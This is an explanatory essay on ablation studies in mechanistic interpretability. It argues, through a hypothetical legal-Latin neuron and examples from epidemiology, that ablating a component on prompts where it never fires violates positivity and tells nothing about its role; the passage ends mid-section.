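# Prompt distributions and the positivity problem in ablation studies of model mechanisms

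## Ablation experiments, prompt sets and components that fire

In an ablation study, a researcher switches off one part of a neural network, runs everything else as usual, and measures how the output changes. The method is standard in mechanistic interpretability, the field that tries to work out which internal computations produce a trained model's behaviour. Unlike scientists who experiment on brains, economies or the weather, researchers can measure and change every internal quantity of a deep learning model exactly, as Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues observe in *Causal Abstraction* (2023).

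Researchers cannot run a model on every input, so every ablation result comes from a particular set of prompts. If the ablated part was inactive on all of them, the experiment gives no information about what that part does when it is active. How serious this problem is depends on what "active" means and how often the parts of real models are active.

### From a prompt to an output

A language model splits a prompt into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and represents each token as a vector. In a transformer, the architecture of nearly all current language models, these vectors pass through a stack of layers, and each layer adds something to them instead of overwriting them. The running total is the residual stream. Leaving out some rescaling, one layer amounts to two additions, which Guo, Pai and colleagues (2024), in *Active-Dormant Attention Heads*, write as

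$$H^{(\ell+1/2)} = H^{(\ell)} + \mathrm{Attn}(H^{(\ell)}), \qquad H^{(\ell+1)} = H^{(\ell+1/2)} + \mathrm{mlp}(H^{(\ell+1/2)}).$$

Here $H^{(\ell)}$ holds the vectors at all positions as they enter layer $\ell$. The attention step carries information from earlier positions to later ones, and the feed-forward step (mlp) transforms each position on its own. After the last layer, the model turns the vector at the final position into a score, called a logit, for every token in its vocabulary. The softmax function converts the logits into probabilities for the next token.

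The intermediate numbers in this computation are called activations. They change with the prompt, while the weights stay fixed after training. A component is any part of the computation that a researcher can intervene on. The most familiar is the neuron, a single number in the middle of a feed-forward block. *Neurons in Large Language Models* (Voita, Ferrando and Nalmpantis, 2023) explains that each neuron has a fixed vector, which the block scales by the neuron's activation and adds to the residual stream, so a neuron at zero contributes nothing. The paper reports a neuron in OPT-66B, an open model from Meta, that activates on variants of the word "weather" and raises the scores of "patterns" and "conditions".

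An attention head is a larger component. Each attention layer runs several heads in parallel. At each position, a head computes weights over that position and all earlier ones, then outputs the weighted average of their "value" vectors.

Single neurons often respond to several unrelated things, so researchers also look for components that the architecture does not supply ready-made. They train a second, small network, a sparse autoencoder, on the model's activations. In the notation of Sun, Stolfo and colleagues (2025), in *Dense SAE Latents Are Features, Not Bugs*, it computes

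$$f(x) = \sigma(W_{\mathrm{enc}}x + b_{\mathrm{enc}}), \qquad \hat{x} = W_{\mathrm{dec}}f(x) + b_{\mathrm{dec}},$$

where $x$ is an activation vector and $\hat{x}$ its reconstruction. The vector $f$ is much longer than $x$, and training pushes most of its entries to zero on any given token. Each entry is a learned feature, ideally one that stands for a single concept.

Mixture-of-experts models add another kind of component, the expert. They replace the feed-forward block with many small ones, and a router picks a few of them for each token. In Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, the main model in Chen and Yao's (2026) *Training-Free Halving of Activated Experts in Fine-Grained Mixture-of-Experts Models*, the router picks 8 of 256 experts in every layer, alongside one expert that is always on.

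A circuit is a subset of a model's components and connections that a researcher claims work together to carry out a task. In *Data-Driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models*, Rai, Geva and Yao (2026) treat the whole model as a directed graph $G$, whose nodes are components and whose edges are the direct paths between them. A circuit $C$ is then a subgraph of $G$. They also point out that circuit studies never define the task formally, but use a dataset of prompts and correct answers in place of a definition. The definition of a circuit therefore depends on the choice of prompts even before any ablation is done.

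### The ablation effect

Let $Y(x)$ be some number that the researcher reads off the model's output on prompt $x$, and let $Y_{\mathrm{ablated}}(x)$ be the same number when the component's activation has a replacement value that does not carry its normal information. The ablation effect on that prompt is

$$e(x) = Y(x) - Y_{\mathrm{ablated}}(x),$$

and the average effect over a prompt distribution $D$ is $\mathbb{E}_{x \sim D}[e(x)]$. In practice the researcher estimates this average from a finite set of study prompts. If a higher $Y$ means better performance, a positive effect means that the component was helping. Effects of opposite sign cancel in the average: a head that raises $Y$ by 2 on half the prompts and lowers it by 2 on the other half scores zero.

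The usual choice of $Y$ is the logit difference, the logit of the correct answer minus the logit of a chosen wrong one. The standard example is indirect object identification. A sentence introduces Mary and John, then ends with "John gave an apple to", and the model should continue with "Mary" rather than "John". Suppose the logit difference is 3 in the normal run, which makes "Mary" about 20 times as probable as "John" (since $e^3 \approx 20$), and 1 when a certain head is ablated. The head's ablation effect on this prompt is then 2. Mueller, Geiger and colleagues (2025) use the logit difference in *MIB*, a benchmark for interpretability methods, but concede that no choice is perfect and that the metric helps to define the task.

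Researchers also have to choose the replacement value. *Optimal ablation for interpretability* (Li and Janson, 2024) describes the main options. Zero ablation sets the activation to 0. Mean ablation sets it to the component's average over the study prompts. Resample ablation uses the component's value on another prompt drawn at random from the same distribution. Optimal ablation, which the paper proposes, uses the constant that least harms the model's average performance on the distribution. The choice makes a large difference even for components that are clearly active. On the indirect-object task in GPT-2 Small, optimal ablation of the median component increased loss by only 11.1% as much as zero ablation did.

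To test a circuit, researchers keep the circuit and ablate everything outside it. Faithfulness measures how much of the full model's behaviour survives:

$$f(C) = \frac{m(C) - m(\varnothing)}{m(G) - m(\varnothing)}.$$

Here $m$ is the average logit difference on a prompt set, $G$ is the full model, and $\varnothing$ is the model with every component ablated. If the average is 3 for the full model, −1 for the fully ablated model and 2.6 for the circuit, faithfulness is 3.6/4, or 0.9. A score of 1 means that the circuit matches the full model, and a score of 0 means that it does no better than the fully ablated model. Rai and colleagues note that the score can leave this range, because it exceeds 1 if the circuit outperforms the full model and is negative if the circuit does worse than the fully ablated model. Since $m$ is an average over prompts, a circuit's faithfulness is defined only relative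 to a prompt set.

### What counts as firing

A component fires on a prompt when its activation exceeds a stated threshold at one or more token positions, and is silent otherwise. Its firing rate over a distribution is the share of prompts on which it fires, or the share of tokens in studies that count tokens instead.

Some components have an obvious threshold for firing. Neurons in older models use the ReLU function, which returns its input when that is positive and 0 otherwise, so a neuron fires when its output is non-zero. Zero is also the threshold for sparse features. *SynthSAEBench* (2026), a benchmark for sparse autoencoders, counts a feature as firing when its activation is above zero. A routed expert fires when the router selects it for a token.

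Most current models have no such clean line. According to *Prox* (2026), the most widely adopted gated feed-forward design in modern language models is SwiGLU, which computes

$$\mathrm{FFN}(x) = (xW_{\mathrm{up}} \odot \mathrm{SiLU}(xW_{\mathrm{gate}}))\,W_{\mathrm{down}}.$$

SiLU is a smooth relative of ReLU. Its output approaches zero for strongly negative inputs but is almost never exactly zero, so researchers have to choose how close to zero counts as off. Singh and Sajjad (2025), in *Interpreting the Effects of Quantization on LLMs*, count a smooth neuron as dead if its activation stays between −0.1 and 0.1 across a whole dataset. This rule is simple, but the cutoff is a convention. Szatkowski, Będkowski and colleagues (2025), in *Universal Properties of Activation Sparsity in Modern Large Language Models*, use model performance instead. They zero out the smallest activations and find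 the largest share they can remove while the model keeps 99% of its performance. This share varies considerably between tasks, so a neuron that is negligible by this standard on one benchmark may not be negligible on another. The share also tends to grow with model size.

Firing is even harder to define for attention heads, because a head's weights always sum to one and it cannot attend to nothing. An idle head typically puts most of its weight on the first token, an attention sink whose value vector is close to zero, so the head's output is also close to zero. One could define idleness by the weight on the first token or by the size of the output, and Sandoval-Segura, Wang and colleagues (2025) tried 12 such definitions in *Identifying and Evaluating Inactive Heads in Pretrained LLMs*. On Llama-3.1-8B, they set the thresholds so that each definition flagged about a tenth of the heads. Even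 the two definitions that agreed best shared only 58% of the heads that either one flagged. Output size was the best measure overall for finding heads that they could remove harmlessly. Looking only at the first token misses other sinks, such as punctuation marks (*Attention Sink Forges Native MoE in Attention Layers*, 2026). Any firing rate for a head or a smooth neuron therefore depends on the rule used to define firing, and a study that reports a rate should state the rule.

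### How often components fire

The best-known figures on silent neurons date from 2023, when Voita and colleagues ran OPT models on more than 20 million tokens of encyclopedia text, code, mathematics, law and other material. In some layers of the largest model, over 70% of the neurons never fired. The researchers acknowledged that they could not tell from this data whether those neurons were incapable of firing or responded only to patterns too rare to appear in the sample.

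Dead neurons are rare in the newer SwiGLU models that Singh and Sajjad tested. They checked the first, middle and last blocks of several models on five datasets, counting a neuron as dead if its activation stayed within ±0.1 across a whole dataset. In the first block, 23% of neurons were dead in OPT-6.7B and 21.5% in Phi-2. In the SwiGLU models (Llama-2-7B, Mistral-7B and two Qwen2.5 models), the share was 0.05% or less in every block they checked.

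Neurons are often inactive on a given token, at least in models that still use ReLU-type functions. Nemotron-H-8B uses a squared ReLU, and *BitSparse* (2026) reports that on average 92.7% of its feed-forward activations are exactly zero. Even so, there may be no dead neurons, since every neuron could fire on about 7% of tokens. Cetin, Peluchetti and colleagues (2026), in *Sparser, Faster, Lighter Transformer Language Models*, trained ReLU models with a mild penalty on activation size, which raised the share of zeros above 99% with negligible loss of performance.

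Sparse features vary widely in how often they fire. Sun and colleagues call a feature dense if it fires on more than 10% of tokens, and some fire on up to half. At the other end, *Insights into a radiology-specialised multimodal large language model with sparse autoencoders* (2025) describes a feature for a raised hemidiaphragm that fired on 159 of 500,000 samples, or 0.03%. It was one of the most interpretable features in the model, so rarity doesn't imply that a feature is meaningless. Rai and colleagues use 600 prompts to discover each circuit. A random sample of that size would miss the hemidiaphragm feature entirely with probability $(1 - 0.000318)^{600}$, or about 83%.

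Some features never fire, and the share of these "dead" features depends as much on the autoencoder as on the model under study. *On the Relationship Between Activation Outliers and Feature Death in Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) reports that the same recipe leaves almost no dead features on GPT-2 but 72% on the protein-structure model AlphaFold3. In the medical search models of *Explanations that Transfer* (2026), the dead share ranged from under 1% to 29% depending on the model and settings, and an extra training term cut the 29% to 0.4%. The measured share also depends on sample size. *Feature Starvation as Geometric Instability in Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) warns that counts within a single batch often mark rare features as dead, and uses windows of ten to fifty million tokens instead.

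Whether a component fires can depend strongly on the kind of text, which is a problem for ablation studies. Guo and colleagues found a head in Llama 2-7B that is active on computer code from GitHub and dormant on Wikipedia articles. When they zeroed its output, the model became much worse at predicting code but hardly changed on Wikipedia. A researcher who tested only on Wikipedia would have concluded that the head was unimportant.

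Experts show the same pattern in a 2026 model. Over 500,000 tokens each of Wikipedia text and code, Chen and Yao found at most one never-used expert per layer. Coverage was nearly complete by this measure, but the 64 busiest experts for code and the 64 busiest for Wikipedia text overlapped by only 16.4%, compared with 25% for random sets. *Understanding Mixture-of-Experts Language Models Beyond Expert Boundaries* (2026) reports that even within experts that two domains share, the domains use largely different neurons.

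Individual neurons can respond to very specific contexts. *Finding Neurons in a Haystack* (2023) documents one neuron that fires on the keyword "return" only in Go code, and another that fires on French text. Ablating such neurons hurt the model's predictions in the matching context and barely affected them elsewhere. The paper also cautions that a neuron may respond to something else so rare that random samples will not reveal it.

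### A neuron for legal Latin

Suppose that a model contains a ReLU neuron that fires only on legal Latin, such as *res judicata*, *mens rea* or *habeas corpus*, and is otherwise similar to the Go and French neurons. To test whether it matters, a researcher zero-ablates it on the arithmetic task from Mueller and colleagues, which has about 75,000 prompts like "What is the sum of 13 and 25?" None of the prompts contains Latin, so the neuron's activation is already 0 at every position, and setting it to 0 changes nothing. $Y(x)$ therefore equals $Y_{\mathrm{ablated}}(x)$ on every prompt, and the average effect is exactly 0, with no sampling noise.

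For a ReLU neuron under zero ablation, silent prompts always contribute nothing, so the average effect splits into two factors:

$$\mathbb{E}_{x \sim D}[e(x)] = P_D(\text{fires}) \times \mathbb{E}_{x \sim D}[e(x) \mid \text{fires}].$$

On the arithmetic prompts, the firing rate $P_D(\text{fires})$ is 0, so the average effect given firing is undefined. The researcher needs that average to know what the neuron does. The neuron might contribute five logits in every court opinion or nothing at all, and the experiment would return the same zero. Testing 75,000 arithmetic prompts on which the neuron never fires gives no more information about court opinions than testing one.

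The result is correct for arithmetic. The researcher's mistake is to conclude that the neuron does nothing, which is a claim about a wider target distribution, such as everything users will send to the model, including court opinions. In causal inference, the condition this experiment violates is called positivity.

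## What positivity requires and where an ablation study breaks it

To learn how a drug affects a group of patients, researchers need some who take it and some who don't. Positivity is the assumption that both are possible in every group the conclusion covers. The legal-Latin experiment violates this assumption because of its selection of prompts, even though the researcher in an ablation study can run every prompt once normally and once with the component switched off.

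### The step that needs positivity

Let $A$ be 1 for people who receive a treatment, such as a drug, and 0 for everyone else. Each person has two potential outcomes: $Y^1$, the outcome they would have with the treatment, and $Y^0$, the outcome without it. The average causal effect in a population is $E[Y^1] - E[Y^0]$. Nobody both receives the treatment and goes without it, so the data contain at most one potential outcome per person, and researchers need assumptions to recover the averages. A quantity is identifiable if the data and the assumptions together allow only one value for it.

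Zivich, Cole and Westreich (2022), in *Positivity*, give the standard derivation. Let $Z$ stand for measured characteristics, such as age and severity of disease, that affect both who takes the drug and how they fare. Then

$$\begin{aligned} E[Y^a] &= \sum_z E[Y^a \mid Z=z]\,\Pr(Z=z) \\ &= \sum_z E[Y^a \mid A=a, Z=z]\,\Pr(Z=z) \\ &= \sum_z E[Y \mid A=a, Z=z]\,\Pr(Z=z). \end{aligned}$$

The top line splits the population into groups of people with the same characteristics and weights each group by its size. The middle line replaces each group with its members who took action $a$. This assumes exchangeability, meaning that within a group, people who took the drug and people who did not would have fared equally well, on average, under the same treatment. The bottom line replaces the potential outcome with the recorded one. This assumes consistency, meaning that a person who takes action $a$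 has the outcome $Y^a$.

Exchangeability alone does not justify the middle line. Suppose that the population includes a group $z'$ whose members cannot take the drug. Then $E[Y^1 \mid A=1, Z=z']$ is an average over nobody, which means dividing zero by zero. The sum contains this undefined term, so the formula gives no value for $E[Y^1]$ at all. Positivity rules the problem out by requiring

$$\Pr(A=a \mid Z=z) \geq \epsilon > 0$$

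for both values of $a$ and for every $z$ that occurs in the target population. The small number $\epsilon$ keeps the probabilities away from zero, since estimates become unstable when almost nobody in a group takes one of the actions.

Zivich and colleagues illustrate the failure with an invented sample of 246 people and two characteristics, $V$ and $W$. Each entry below gives the number of people who had the outcome out of the total in that cell.

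| Group | Took the action ($A=1$) | Did not ($A=0$) |
|---|---|---|
| $V=1, W=1$ | 7 of 17 | 18 of 50 |
| $V=1, W=0$ | 9 of 38 | 11 of 26 |
| $V=0, W=1$ | 15 of 75 | 11 of 25 |
| $V=0, W=0$ | 7 of 15 | 0 of 0 |

If the groups have the same relative sizes in the population as in the sample, the formula gives about 0.28 for $E[Y^1]$. For $E[Y^0]$ it gives $0.387 + 0.061q$, where $q$ is the risk that people in the bottom row would face without the action. The data contain no information about $q$, but a risk must lie between 0 and 1, so $E[Y^0]$ could be anything from 0.39 to 0.45.

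### Impossible comparisons and missing ones

We cannot tell from the sample why the bottom-right cell is empty. Zivich and colleagues describe two populations that could have produced it. In one, people with $V=0$ and $W=0$ can never have $A=0$, so the cell would stay empty in a sample of any size. This is a deterministic violation of positivity. In the other, each of these people has a 1% chance of having $A=0$, but the sample happens to include none who do. This is a stochastic violation. Westreich and Cole had drawn the same distinction in 2010.

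Men cannot have a hysterectomy, so researchers cannot study how it affects heart disease among all adults. This is a deterministic violation of positivity. A violation can also be stochastic. If researchers group people by exact year of age, their sample may by chance include no 47-year-olds who take aspirin, even though some 47-year-olds do.

Doctors occasionally give penicillin to patients who are allergic to it, but only by mistake. The probability of treatment is therefore above zero, yet Zivich and colleagues still regard positivity as structurally violated for these patients. Deciding whether such rare mistakes could support a useful comparison requires subject-matter knowledge as well as the formula.

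The researchers in the 1% population should expect an empty cell, although Zivich and colleagues call them "unlucky". With 15 people in the group, the chance that none of them has $A=0$ is $0.99^{15}$, or about 86%. The researchers would need roughly 300 people in that group for a 95% chance of seeing at least one with $A=0$. More data can fix a stochastic violation but not a deterministic one. Larger samples also fail to fix a stochastic violation when $Z$ includes a continuous characteristic, such as exact body weight, because almost every person then forms a group of one.

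Prompts seem to raise the same difficulty in an extreme form, since nearly every long prompt is unique. If a researcher could run each prompt in only one condition, they would have almost no exact matches to compare.

### Every prompt can run both ways

In an ablation study, the prompt takes the place of the patient, the ablation is the treatment, and the outcome is whatever number the researcher measures from the output. Positivity of assignment requires every kind of prompt in the study to have a non-zero chance of being run normally and a non-zero chance of being run with the ablation.

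Randomised trials normally satisfy this condition, as *Extending inferences from a randomized trial to a new target population* (2018) notes, because the investigators control who receives which treatment. Ablation studies satisfy it more completely, because they produce both $Y(x)$ and $Y_{\mathrm{ablated}}(x)$ for every prompt, while a trial shows only one outcome per patient. The weights stay fixed, so nothing from one run carries over to the next. Each prompt serves as its own comparison, so the researcher does not need exchangeability between two groups. No potential outcome is missing for the study prompts, so estimating the average effect over them raises no positivity problem.

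Positivity fails if the researcher treats firing as the treatment instead of intervening, and compares outputs on prompts where the neuron fires with outputs on prompts where it is silent. With fixed weights, the prompt determines every activation, so the probability of firing given the full prompt is either 0 or 1.

Chen and Darwiche (2024), in *Identifying Causal Effects Under Functional Dependencies*, state that if one variable is a function of another, the requirement that every combination of their values has positive probability cannot hold. In one example, a person's country determines the legal driving age, so no dataset pairs a country with another country's driving age. They also prove that observational data cannot identify a treatment's effect on a downstream outcome without assuming that every level of the treatment has positive probability. A neuron that never fires in a dataset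 fails that requirement.

A researcher could restore some overlap by grouping prompts more coarsely. For example, a group of court opinions of similar length would include some with Latin and some without. But exchangeability then becomes doubtful, because the opinions with Latin may be older or more formal, and the model may predict their next words better or worse for reasons unrelated to the neuron. Ablation avoids this trade-off because the researcher changes the neuron without changing the prompt.

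One could still object that ablation doesn't provide two treatment levels on a silent prompt. A silent ReLU neuron has activation 0 in both the normal and the ablated run, so the two runs differ only in their labels. If the treatment is the activation, on or off, then the "on" level never occurs on these prompts, and positivity of assignment fails.

That description is accurate, but it applies to the question of what would happen if the researcher forced the neuron to fire on a prompt where it is naturally silent. An ablation study is meant to measure what the neuron contributes when it fires on its own. On a prompt where it does, both levels are available because the neuron is on in the normal run and off in the ablated run. The arithmetic experiment therefore lacks prompts on which the neuron fires, and adding a second condition for the arithmetic prompts would not supply them.

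### The prompts that never enter the study

Epidemiologists meet this problem when they want to apply a trial's results to people outside it. They let $S=1$ for people in the trial, and let $X$ stand for the characteristics they need to adjust for. *Sensitivity analysis using bias functions for studies extending inferences* (2019) gives the formula for the average potential outcome in the whole target population:

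$$E[Y^a] = E\left[\frac{S\; I(A=a)\; Y}{\Pr[S=1 \mid X]\;\Pr[A=a \mid X, S=1]}\right].$$

The indicator $I(A=a)$ is 1 for people who received treatment $a$ and 0 for everyone else. The formula gives each trial member a weight. If people of a certain kind had a 10% chance of joining the trial and a 50% chance of receiving the drug once enrolled, each of them who received the drug counts as $1/(0.1 \times 0.5) = 20$ people.

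The denominator contains two probabilities, and both must be above zero. $\Pr[A=a \mid X, S=1]$ is the chance of each treatment within the trial, so it corresponds to positivity of assignment. $\Pr[S=1 \mid X]$ is the chance of being in the trial. Positivity of participation requires this chance to be above zero for every kind of person in the target population. If a trial admits nobody over 75, the researchers have no one to weight up to represent people of 80, however carefully they randomise everyone else.

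Ablation studies can leave out prompts on which a neuron fires in the same way. Suppose the target distribution is all user traffic. For a ReLU neuron under zero ablation, the average effect over this traffic is again the firing rate times the average effect given firing. The researcher can estimate the firing rate without ablating anything, by running the model on a sample of the traffic and counting how often the neuron fires. But estimating the average effect given firing requires study prompts on which the neuron fires. If there are none, the study has no effects to average, so its version of that average is undefined, like the undefined term in the identification formula.

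Suppose the legal-Latin neuron fires on 1% of user prompts. If it adds 5 logits whenever it fires, its average effect over user traffic is 0.05 logits. If it subtracts 5, the average is −0.05, and if it does nothing, the average is 0. The arithmetic experiment is compatible with all three averages. It also doesn't limit what the average could be. The invented sample did limit the possible answers, because a risk must lie between 0 and 1, but a logit difference has no such bounds.

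The legal-Latin experiment therefore violates positivity of participation. The target distribution includes prompts on which the neuron fires, but those prompts had no chance of entering the study.

Positivity violations in ablation studies can also be deterministic or stochastic. A template that produces only questions about sums will never produce *habeas corpus*, so generating more prompts from it cannot help. A random sample of real inputs can miss a rare feature by chance, but a larger sample makes this less likely. The hemidiaphragm feature fires on about 0.03% of radiology samples, so a random sample of about 10,000 would have a 95% chance of including at least one that activates it. With either kind of violation, the researcher sees a component that never fired and an ablation effect of zero.

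Some neurons may also be unable to fire on any input, which would not violate positivity. Positivity is required only for kinds of prompt that occur in the target distribution, and no prompt there makes such a neuron fire. The zero effect measured under zero ablation is therefore the neuron's complete effect on the target distribution. Some of the silent neurons that Voita and colleagues found in OPT-66B may be of this kind.

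*Extending inferences from a randomized trial to a new target population* warns that positivity of participation can be hard to verify from data, and recommends that researchers use their knowledge of the subject to examine it. Interpretability researchers have one advantage here, since they can measure firing directly on any prompts they can obtain. But including firing prompts in the study is not always enough, because the formula also assumes that people with the same $X$ would have the same average outcomes inside and outside the trial. If $X$ records only whether the neuron fires, then the firing prompts in the study must resemble those in the target. A neuron that fires on legal Latin and on the Latin names of plants might matter greatly in court opinions and hardly at all in botany. A study whose only firing prompts came from botany would then give the wrong answer for law, so $X$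 would also have to record whether a prompt is about law or botany.

### When zero is the right answer

A sceptic could reply that nothing is missing, because a zero is as much a finding as any other value. On this view, the neuron has no effect on arithmetic prompts, the experiment measured that correctly, and every term in the average over those prompts has a definite value.

This is right about the average over the study prompts. The neuron doesn't help the model add 13 and 25, and a researcher who only wants to know that needn't test it on court opinions. A company that used the model only for arithmetic could safely remove the neuron. In both cases the target distribution contains the same kind of prompts as the study, so positivity of participation holds.

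The zero effect does not support a claim about the neuron's role in the model. Suppose investigators test an antibiotic on people who have no bacterial infection, in a properly randomised trial with many people in both arms. The drug clears no infections because there are none to clear, so the zero is accurate for these participants. It does not show that the antibiotic is ineffective, because that claim is about infected people and the trial enrolled none.

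Researchers often mistake a component's average effect over the study prompts for its role because they never state their estimand, the exact quantity they want to learn. *Position: Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (Joshi, Mueller and colleagues, 2026) gives "What does this head do?" as an example of a question whose target usually remains implicit. The question could refer to the head's average effect on arithmetic, its average effect on all traffic, or its effect on the prompts where it is active. If the head is inactive on arithmetic, the arithmetic experiment measures only the first of these effects.

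Positivity requires people in each cell, but none of them need to have the outcome. Suppose the bottom-right cell of the invented sample had contained 20 people, none of whom had the outcome. The risk there would be 0 of 20, which is 0, and the calculation would work. The cell is actually empty, so its risk is 0 of 0, which is undefined.

In the corresponding ablation result, a neuron fires on many study prompts, but removing it leaves $Y$ unchanged. Suppose the legal-Latin neuron fires on 500 court opinions and the researcher's outcome is the logit of "13" minus the logit of "25". The neuron may have no effect on this difference while strongly raising the logit of "corpus". The effect on $Y$ given firing is then defined and equal to zero. To detect what the neuron does, the researcher needs a better outcome measure rather than more prompts of the same kind.

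Other parts of the model can also hide an effect. *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference* (Hu, Jiang et al., 2026) cites earlier work showing that when researchers ablate an attention head, later components partly compensate, by an amount that varies between inputs. A head could therefore contribute to the answer yet show only a small ablation effect. Here too the prompts gave the head an opportunity to act, so the small effect is evidence about an active head, although the researcher still has to interpret it. Prompts on which a ReLU neuron is silent provide no such evidence.

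### Exposure opportunity

In the mid-1980s, well before interpretability researchers began to ablate neurons, epidemiologists argued about whether case-control studies should include people who could not have had the exposure being studied. These studies compare people who have a disease with people who do not and look for differences in past exposures. For example, a study of oral contraceptives and blood clots could include or exclude men, who have no exposure opportunity, or exposure potential, because something about them prevents the exposure entirely. The proposal to exclude such people became known as the exposure potential restriction rule (Labrecque, Poole and Stang, 2025, *The exposure potential restriction rule revisited*).

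Supporters of the rule worried that including people who could not be exposed would pull the estimate towards no effect. In 1986 Poole considered infertile women in studies of oral contraceptives and heart attacks. He showed that including them does not weaken the estimate as long as infertility itself does not distort the comparison.

Rozemeijer, le Cessie and colleagues, in *Exposure Opportunity*, make the same point with invented data on contraceptives and blood clots. Among women, 80 cases and 360 controls use contraceptives, while 40 cases and 360 controls do not. The odds of being a case are $80/360$ for users and $40/360$ for non-users, an odds ratio of 2. Adding 80 male cases and 720 male controls brings the non-users to 120 cases and 1,080 controls. The odds ratio is still 2, but the estimate is more precise, since the standard error is 1.32 times as large without the men.

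Including the men leaves the odds ratio unbiased here only because they have the same risk of clots as women who do not use contraceptives. In another scenario, the researchers raise the number of male cases to 200. The non-user odds become $240/1{,}080$, the same as for users, so the crude odds ratio falls to 1 even though contraceptives are as dangerous to women as before. Adjusting for sex restores the ratio of 2, but the men then add no precision to the estimate.

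Labrecque and colleagues stress that including men in the data does not make them part of the target population. People without exposure potential may help researchers estimate outcomes without the exposure, but a causal effect is properly about people who could experience either level. They add that exposure potential is rarely truly zero. "No exposure potential" often means that the exposure is extremely unlikely, as when a drug is strongly inadvisable for certain patients but doctors could still give it to them.

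A silent prompt resembles a person without exposure opportunity, because it cannot be used to measure what the component's natural firing does. Silent prompts change the result of an ablation study, since each one adds an effect of zero to the average. Men in the case-control study, by contrast, join only the non-user group and leave its odds unchanged if their risk is the same. Suppose a neuron adds 5 logits on each of 10 firing prompts, so that the average effect is 5. Adding 990 silent prompts lowers the average to 0.05, although the neuron behaves exactly as before. With no firing prompts, the average is 0.

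The supporters' worry about dilution is therefore justified for ablation averages, though it was too broad for case-control studies. A researcher estimating the effect given firing should average over firing prompts only, while one estimating the average effect over all user traffic should also include silent prompts, in the same proportion as in the traffic.

### What interpretability papers assume

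Economists who claim a causal effect usually state the assumptions that identify it. Lin and Liu (2026), in *Position: Mechanistic Interpretability Must Disclose Identification Assumptions for Causal Claims*, argue that interpretability researchers should do the same. They audited 30 published papers and report that none had a section dedicated to identification assumptions. Depending on how strictly they resolved disagreements between coders, they found that 19 to 26 of the papers used a measure such as faithfulness as causal support without stating what would justify doing so.

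The figure of 0 out of 30 is weaker evidence than it looks, because the two coders worked from titles, abstracts and other basic details, and an abstract rarely reveals whether a paper has such a section. A smaller audit of ten papers is better evidence because the coder also searched the main text. None had a dedicated section. Six discussed their assumptions in part, and four did not state any. Lin and Liu chose these papers by hand, so the counts show that the omission occurs in well-known work but do not measure how common it is across the field.

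None of the assumptions Lin and Liu list concerns prompt coverage. For activation patching, in which researchers replace a component's activation with its value from another run, they require that the chosen components account for all the causal pathways, that the patch not switch on dormant parallel circuits, and that the output measure capture the property of interest. Their conditions for combining probing with ablation include that the ablation remove all the relevant content. A researcher could meet all these conditions for the legal-Latin neuron and still test it only on arithmetic. Lin and Liu warn that an ablation may have no effect because the model spreads a representation over many components, but they don't mention that the component may have been inactive on the prompts tested.

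Joshi and colleagues come closer to the problem. They hold that interventions such as ablation support claims about how an edit changes a measure of behaviour "over a set of prompts". In their account, ablating a circuit shows an effect on the evaluated prompts, and claiming that the mechanism generalises beyond them is a further step. They also annotated 186 claims from 50 papers and judged that the wording of about half could suggest more than the method established. One recurring pattern was generalising from a single distribution of prompts.

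They also explain that a property can stay hidden until someone uses the right test. Two iron filings, one magnetised and one not, look and weigh the same, and only a magnet separates them. They argue that, for the same reason, researchers cannot test whether a model represents sentiment separately from topic without observing cases in which one changes and the other doesn't. This is very close to positivity, because what can be identified depends on the variation in the data. The legal-Latin neuron is a simple example, since a working neuron and a useless one behave identically on arithmetic but differently on a court opinion.

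Other recent proposals address related problems. *Certified Interventional Fidelity* (2026) treats a reported score as having no fixed meaning until the researcher specifies the population of intervention tests it averages over. Hu and colleagues propose five principles for inferring mechanisms and warn that every inference depends on how researchers measure. They ask researchers to distinguish a component's causal relevance from its causal role and to look for what stays stable across conditions. Following that advice would often reveal a narrow prompt set, but none of the principles requires the component to be active on the study prompts.

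The nearest formal counterpart is the "blind space" defined in *What Can Activation Patching Actually Establish?* (Kadu, Kalyanasundaram and Krishnan, 2026). An experiment cannot distinguish two hypotheses about how internal states affect the output if they make the same prediction at every state the experiment reaches. The blind space is the set of all differences between such hypotheses. Suppose the legal-Latin neuron adds $\lambda a$ to the output, where $a$ is its activation and $\lambda$ is unknown. Zero ablation on arithmetic prompts reaches only $a=0$, where $\lambda a$ is zero for any $\lambda$. Every value of $\lambda$ therefore fits the data, so the term lies in the blind space.

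Kadu and colleagues developed the idea for interactions between pairs of components. In 171 of 185 runs on GPT-2 small and two Qwen models, a predicted interaction was more than ten times as visible, in mean square, when they changed both components together as when they changed one at a time. The framework concerns internal states and does not address whether the prompts represent a target distribution. Still, their checklist includes recording the states an experiment reaches as well as the outputs, which would reveal that a neuron had stayed at zero throughout.

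Positivity is a concept from epidemiology, not an established term for this problem in interpretability. Its application to prompt sets is close but not perfect, because discussions of positivity usually begin with assignment, which is not a problem in ablation studies. The condition missing from a list like Lin and Liu's would be that every kind of target prompt on which the component fires has a non-zero chance of being among the study prompts.

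## What each kind of ablation reports when a component is silent

In the arithmetic experiment, ablating the legal-Latin neuron had no effect at all because the researcher replaced an activation of 0 with 0. But many components never have an activation of exactly 0, and most ablation methods can insert some other value. An ablation can then change the output even on prompts where the component is silent, and that change reveals little about what the component does when it fires.

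### Firing prompts and silent prompts

Let $p$ be the component's firing rate on the study prompts. The average ablation effect is

$$\mathbb{E}[e(x)] = p\,\mathbb{E}[e(x) \mid \text{fires}] + (1-p)\,\mathbb{E}[e(x) \mid \text{silent}].$$

Suppose a component fires on 20% of the prompts, with an average effect of 2 logits on those prompts and −0.1 logits on the rest. The overall average is $0.4 - 0.08 = 0.32$ logits. The 2-logit average measures what the component contributes when it is active, while the −0.1-logit average depends mostly on the replacement value.

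If $p = 0$, the average over firing prompts is undefined, as it was for arithmetic, and the overall average comes entirely from silent prompts. An undefined effect is easy to mistake for a zero effect. For example, if the code initializes a table of effects with zeros, the entry for a component that never fires will stay 0 when it should be blank.

### What each method inserts

A transformer has no null value for a component's output, so every ablation has to write something in its place, as *Through the Looking Glass* (2026) points out. Suppose that a component with activation $a(x)$ adds $a(x)w$ to the residual stream, where $w$ is its fixed vector. Replacing the activation with $v$ changes the stream by

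$$(v - a(x))\,w.$$

*What Do Sparse Autoencoder Feature Discovery Scores Identify?* (Guo, Li and Chen, 2026) writes the ablation of a sparse feature in this form, with $v = 0$ for zero ablation and $v$ set to a fixed reference value for mean ablation. If the feature is silent, $a(x) = 0$, so zero ablation changes nothing and any nonzero $v$ adds $vw$.

For a component whose activation is exactly 0 on every study prompt, the methods give these results:

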